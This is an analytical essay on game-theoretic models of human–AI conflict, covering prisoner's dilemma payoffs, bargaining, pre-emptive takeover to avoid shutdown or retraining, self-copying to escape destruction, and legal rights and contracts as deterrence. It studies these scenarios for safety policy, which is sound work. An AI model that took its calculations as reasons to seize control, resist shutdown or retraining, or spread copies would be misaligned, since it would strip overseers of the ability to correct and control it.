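In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein argue that humans and AI systems will probably be in a prisoner's dilemma under existing law. Their model covers AI systems that can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. These systems are strong enough to have some chance of escaping human control, but not to overpower humanity without risk. Each side either attacks or ignores the other. In each pair of payoffs, the AI's is listed first.

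| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans can attack an AI by shutting it down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and an AI attacks humans by doing anything that stops them from pursuing their goals. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker takes everything that survives, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that fighting destroys resources, most of all when both sides attack. They expect attackers to aim for a permanent victory, since an enemy with some power left could strike back. Under these assumptions, each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, even though each would get three times as much from peace as from mutual attack.

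The law contributes to this by treating an AI system as its developer's property. A company whose model shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. If the model resisted, the authorities would side with the company. The company would get most of the benefit from the shutdown, but the AI's retaliation could harm anyone.

Salib and Goldstein therefore argue that humans can't deter such an AI by threatening to punish it, because it already expects them to shut it down if they can. In the deterrence condition, *q* is then about as high as *p*. Deterrence can fail even when *q* is well below *p*. If the chance that humans shut down a well-behaved AI is already 0.5, raising it to 0.9 after a power grab adds only 0.4, which isn't quite enough to deter the AI.

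The prediction of conflict depends heavily on the assumed payoffs. Salib and Goldstein accept that the situation could instead resemble Chicken, or an assurance game, where each side prefers peace if it expects the other to keep it. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it applies widely and partly because it is the hardest case to resolve. Its difficulty makes it a good test for a remedy but isn't evidence that the dilemma will arise. A developer may well tolerate an imperfect model for as long as it is useful.

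### Why not make a deal?

The attack-or-ignore model leaves out negotiation. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein observes that most conflicts don't end in war, because war destroys things the two sides could have shared. He applies political scientist James Fearon's 1995 bargaining model.

Suppose humans and an AI are dividing resources worth 1. A war would destroy a fifth of them and leave the winner with the rest. If each side has an even chance of winning, war is worth 0.4 to each, so both would do better with any deal that gives each more than 0.4. If the AI has a 30 per cent chance, it should accept anything above 0.24 and humans anything above 0.56. A deal that both sides prefer to war exists whenever they agree about the odds and war destroys something.

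Humans and an AI may disagree about who would win a war. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 70 per cent, each expects 0.56 from war, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AI systems because no one has fought such a war before, test scores don't translate into chances of victory, and weapons that work on people may do nothing to software. Many people may also assume that AI systems will always be docile, in which case they would put their own chance of winning at 1 and see no reason to bargain.

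Developers could reduce the disagreement by measuring what their models can do and studying how they reason, and Goldstein recommends both. But reading the other side's mind mostly reveals its intentions. An AI could sincerely plan to retaliate, and both sides could still be wrong about whether the plan would work.

Even a war that both sides want to limit might escalate. In one of Goldstein's examples, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to show it too. Human enemies have often limited their wars by observing obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas, and each side has had cities and civilians that the other could hit in return. An AI may have no cities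 or civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

A threatener needs to be able to promise a limited punishment for a limited offence. If humans can only switch an AI off, an AI that has committed a minor transgression faces no further punishment for a major one. Goldstein suggests publishing lists that match each kind of damage to a specific penalty, such as the loss of a particular computer cluster. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that a dispute could be about its borders.

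### Trust, pre-emption and the chance of shutdown

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI would seize control to avoid a shutdown. In his model, the AI gets 1 for every period in which it operates, and humans shut it down with a fixed probability *h* in each period. The AI values a reward one period away at a fraction γ of an immediate one, so a γ near 1 means that it is patient. If it cooperates, its expected total is

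1 / (1 − γ(1 − *h*)).

If it takes over, it loses a one-off amount *C* and the reward for the current period, but it then operates for ever. Its total is

γ / (1 − γ) − *C*.

With γ at 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth about 50 and taking over is worth 99 − *C*, so the AI takes over if *C* is below about 49. A less patient AI with γ at 0.9, facing a 10 per cent chance of shutdown per period, takes over only if *C* is below about 3.7. With γ at 0.5, the AI wouldn't take over even if *C* were zero and it faced a 50 per cent chance of shutdown per period.

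Saklakov then lets humans respond by either trusting the AI or shutting it down pre-emptively, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI would lose by taking over, trust and cooperation can be stable. If it would gain, or at least lose nothing, he argues that humans who know this will shut it down, and that the AI will fight because it expects them to do so.

The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so it doesn't show that human threats are useless. Humans in the model can shut down a cooperative AI but can't punish one that rebels, so *q* is positive and *p* is zero. If a takeover attempt could fail, and failure meant permanent shutdown, the patient AI in the first example (with *C* at 1) would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was above 52 per cent.

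Reducing the chance that humans shut down a cooperative AI also makes rebellion less attractive. If *h* falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the most the patient AI would give up for control falls from about 49 to about 8. If *h* is zero, the AI has no reason to take over. Humans who keep the ability to shut down an AI for misconduct are therefore much safer if the AI believes they won't shut it down otherwise.

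Humans may still pre-empt an AI that has no wish to rebel, because they can't be sure of its intentions. Suppose they would gain 10 by trusting a cooperative AI, lose 990 in a takeover and get 0 by shutting the AI down. They would do better to shut it down if they thought a takeover was more than 1 per cent likely. The 180 clean test runs in the earlier blackmail example wouldn't be enough to reassure them, because that many runs can normally rule out only rates above about 1.7 per cent. Saklakov adds that calculating a complex agent's incentives exactly may be intractable, but that result is about the hardest cases and doesn't rule out useful tests of a particular model.

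### When a change in access is a reason to strike first

Saklakov treats the AI's abilities as fixed. Goldstein argues that expecting them to grow is itself a cause of war, even if both sides agree about the odds.

Suppose the two sides divide resources worth 1 this year and the same again next year. A war this year would decide who gets both and destroy a fifth of each. Humans have an 80 per cent chance of winning now but would have only a 30 per cent chance next year. Fighting now is worth 1.28 to them. If they wait, the AI could offer them as little as 0.24 next year, because a war would then be worth only that much to them. Even if the AI gave them everything this year, they would get only 1.24 in total. The AI would be willing to promise them more next year, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep the promise.

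If the humans' chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, a deal would be possible, because next year's share would be at least 0.4 and the AI could make up the rest this year. The danger therefore comes from large, sudden shifts. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect them from AI. Developers can improve models predictably by using more data and computing power, some abilities appear abruptly as models grow, and AI systems may increasingly improve themselves. He suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, especially when the growth comes from self-improvement.

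A change in access to the other side's mind can have the same effect. Suppose humans and the AI can each disable the other's threat 20 per cent of the time, so both are deterred. The AI then learns that developers are working on a retraining method that would disable its threat 70 per cent of the time. If the method works, the AI's threat will no longer deter humans from acting against it, and it will lose 6 when they do. If the AI seizes power now, it gains 4 but has a 72 per cent chance of losing 10, an average loss of 3.2. Assuming that seizing power would also prevent the later loss, the AI does better to act now if it thinks the method is more than 53 per cent likely to work.

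Humans would face the same temptation if the AI were getting better at persuading or deceiving them. Shutting it down now would give them an average payoff of −4. Waiting would give them −6 if the AI neutralised their threat, so they should shut it down now if they think this is more than two-thirds likely. Deterrence that works now can therefore fail if one side expects its own threat to be neutralised later.

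Access is difficult to negotiate. Goldstein points out that an AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later dispute. He compares this to the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would have had an advantage in the next war. Agreeing to inspection or retraining would also weaken the AI in later disputes, so humans might have to offer something lasting in return.

### Can anyone deter an uncontrolled AI?

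In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory doubt that deterrence would work against a powerful AI outside human control. Deterrence requires an adversary that notices threats, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. They think such an AI is unlikely to share these incentives. If it can also copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computers and energy, then sanctions, lawsuits and even physical force may have little effect on it.

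This argument comes with no model, and its two parts aren't equally convincing. The AI it describes wants to preserve itself, so it has something to lose, and an AI able to secure its own energy supply could presumably understand a threat to cut that supply off. An AI indifferent to its own survival would be harder to threaten, but it might still care about whatever it was trying to achieve.

The argument about copies is stronger. Suppose humans have an independent 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each copy, and the AI is satisfied if one survives. With eight copies, humans have a 43 per cent chance of destroying them all, which is just enough to deter a power grab, but a ninth copy lowers the chance to 39 per cent, which is too low. Containing the AI before it spreads is therefore much more useful than threatening it afterwards.

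Generous and colleagues recommend monitoring, studying rogue AI on isolated machines, and preparing specialist teams. They also want better secrecy, because developers train AI systems on text that describes how people detect and counter malicious behaviour, and a hostile AI could learn those methods from it. But to deter the AI, humans would have to publicise that they can respond while hiding how.

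Keeping AI dependent on people is one way to make deterrence more stable. AI systems currently need data centres and power grids that people maintain, so an AI that wiped out humanity would eventually stop working too. Nobody has to decide to carry out this punishment, so the AI can't prevent it by changing anyone's mind. Governments could try to preserve this dependence by controlling the supply of chips and requiring data centres that can't run without human workers.

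An AI's dependence on human technicians protects people only from extinction, since the AI could still take power and keep the technicians it needed. This protection would also weaken as robots took over maintenance, and businesses have good reason to automate that work.

A more drastic idea is to give the AI a strong desire for its own survival, or that of some object people could easily destroy, and to set up a switch that destroys the AI or the object if people lose control. One simple desire might be easier to instil than a full set of human values. But an AI that cared more about its own survival would have more reason to resist an ordinary shutdown, and a false alarm could destroy the thing that was keeping it in check.

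### Giving the AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose making AI systems deterrable by giving them legal rights. They first consider a basic right not to be shut down, deleted or given new goals without good reason. In their model, humans can then exploit the AI by making it work mostly for them, and the AI can obey or attack. The right raises an exploited AI's payoff from obeying to 1,500, compared with 1,000 from attacking, so it obeys. Humans get 3,500 from exploiting the AI and 3,000 from leaving it alone, so they exploit it and neither side attacks.

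Under this peace, humans would put themselves in danger if they became kinder and left the AI alone, because it could then get 5,000 by attacking them but only 3,000 by obeying. The arrangement is also sensitive to the payoffs. If an unprovoked attack in the original model brought in 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right could work, because humans would need to keep more than 3,000 and the AI would need more than 1,000, which adds up to more than there is to share.

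They prefer to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over harm done to them, as companies already can. Humans and AIs couldn't enforce a contract not to destroy each other, since the destroyed side couldn't sue. But they could make many smaller deals, such as trading computing power for a cancer cure, and an attack would end this trade.

Suppose that lasting peace in the attack-or-ignore table also lets the two sides trade. If trade is worth more than 2,000 to each side, a side that expects peace gets more by keeping it than the 5,000 it would get by attacking. A side that expects an attack still does better to attack, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. If trade is worth 4,000 to each side, a side should keep the peace when it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to do so. If trade is worth 2,500, that threshold rises to two-thirds.

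Property also makes threats more effective. Humans could fine an AI that had wealth, or stop it from trading, instead of choosing between shutting it down and doing nothing. In the running example, the humans' weakened threat carries a 0.36 chance of punishment, which is too low to deter an AI with 10 to lose but would deter one with 12 to lose, as long as humans let an AI that behaved well keep its wealth and continue trading.

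Trade can also shift the balance of power. An AI that accepts payment in computing power may become more capable, and Goldstein's own account of power shifts suggests that humans might then want to strike before it grows further. Salib and Goldstein think AI systems are less likely to use their rights dangerously than this suggests, because the rights also increase the benefits of peace.

Trade also requires humans to have something worth buying. One argument is that even if AI systems become better at every task, they may benefit from leaving some work to people so that they can concentrate on more valuable work. This principle, called comparative advantage, implies that an AI does better by trading with people than by ignoring them. It doesn't show that trading is better for the AI than seizing people's land and power stations, which is the choice that matters here.

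### Making promises to a mind that humans can reset

Humans could reward an AI without giving it immediate power, for instance by promising to run it later or to spend money on its behalf, but the AI would have to trust them to keep the promise. Salib and Goldstein doubt that humans can credibly promise to respect an AI's basic rights as it becomes more capable, because these rights benefit the AI only by making humans worse off. The more valuable the AI's work becomes, the more humans stand to gain by breaking the promise.

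Resetting makes this worse. If a developer breaks a promise and then restores the AI to an earlier version, the AI won't know about the broken promise, so it can't complain, retaliate or refuse the next deal. The developer could also make offers to one restored version after another until it found the smallest offer the AI would accept. Or it could retrain the AI so that it no longer wanted what it had been promised.

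Reputation can still give the developer a reason to keep its promises if someone else remembers whether it did. Suppose a developer gains 4 by breaking a promise, but ten later AI systems will each refuse a deal worth 1 to the developer if they find out. The developer does better by keeping the promise if the chance that they find out is above 40 per cent. Since AI systems learn from public writing, a published record of kept and broken promises could reach them, unless the developer filters it out of their training. The AI also has to believe that the offer is real, and models that have learned to suspect tests have good reason to doubt it.

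A developer could make its promises more credible by giving up some control over whether it keeps them. An independent trustee could hold the payment, along with a saved copy of the AI that remembers the agreement. A court could treat an unauthorised reset as a breach of contract. Lawmakers could repeal these protections, but changing a law is usually slower and more public than a decision within a company. Without such protections, contract rights would do little for the AI, because the developer could wait until the AI had done its part and then erase the AI.

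The AI also cannot inspect its developers, which weakens their threats as well as their promises. Their threat to shut it down after a power grab works only if it believes they will leave it running when it behaves well. They may struggle to convince it of this if they remain free to reset it whenever they like.
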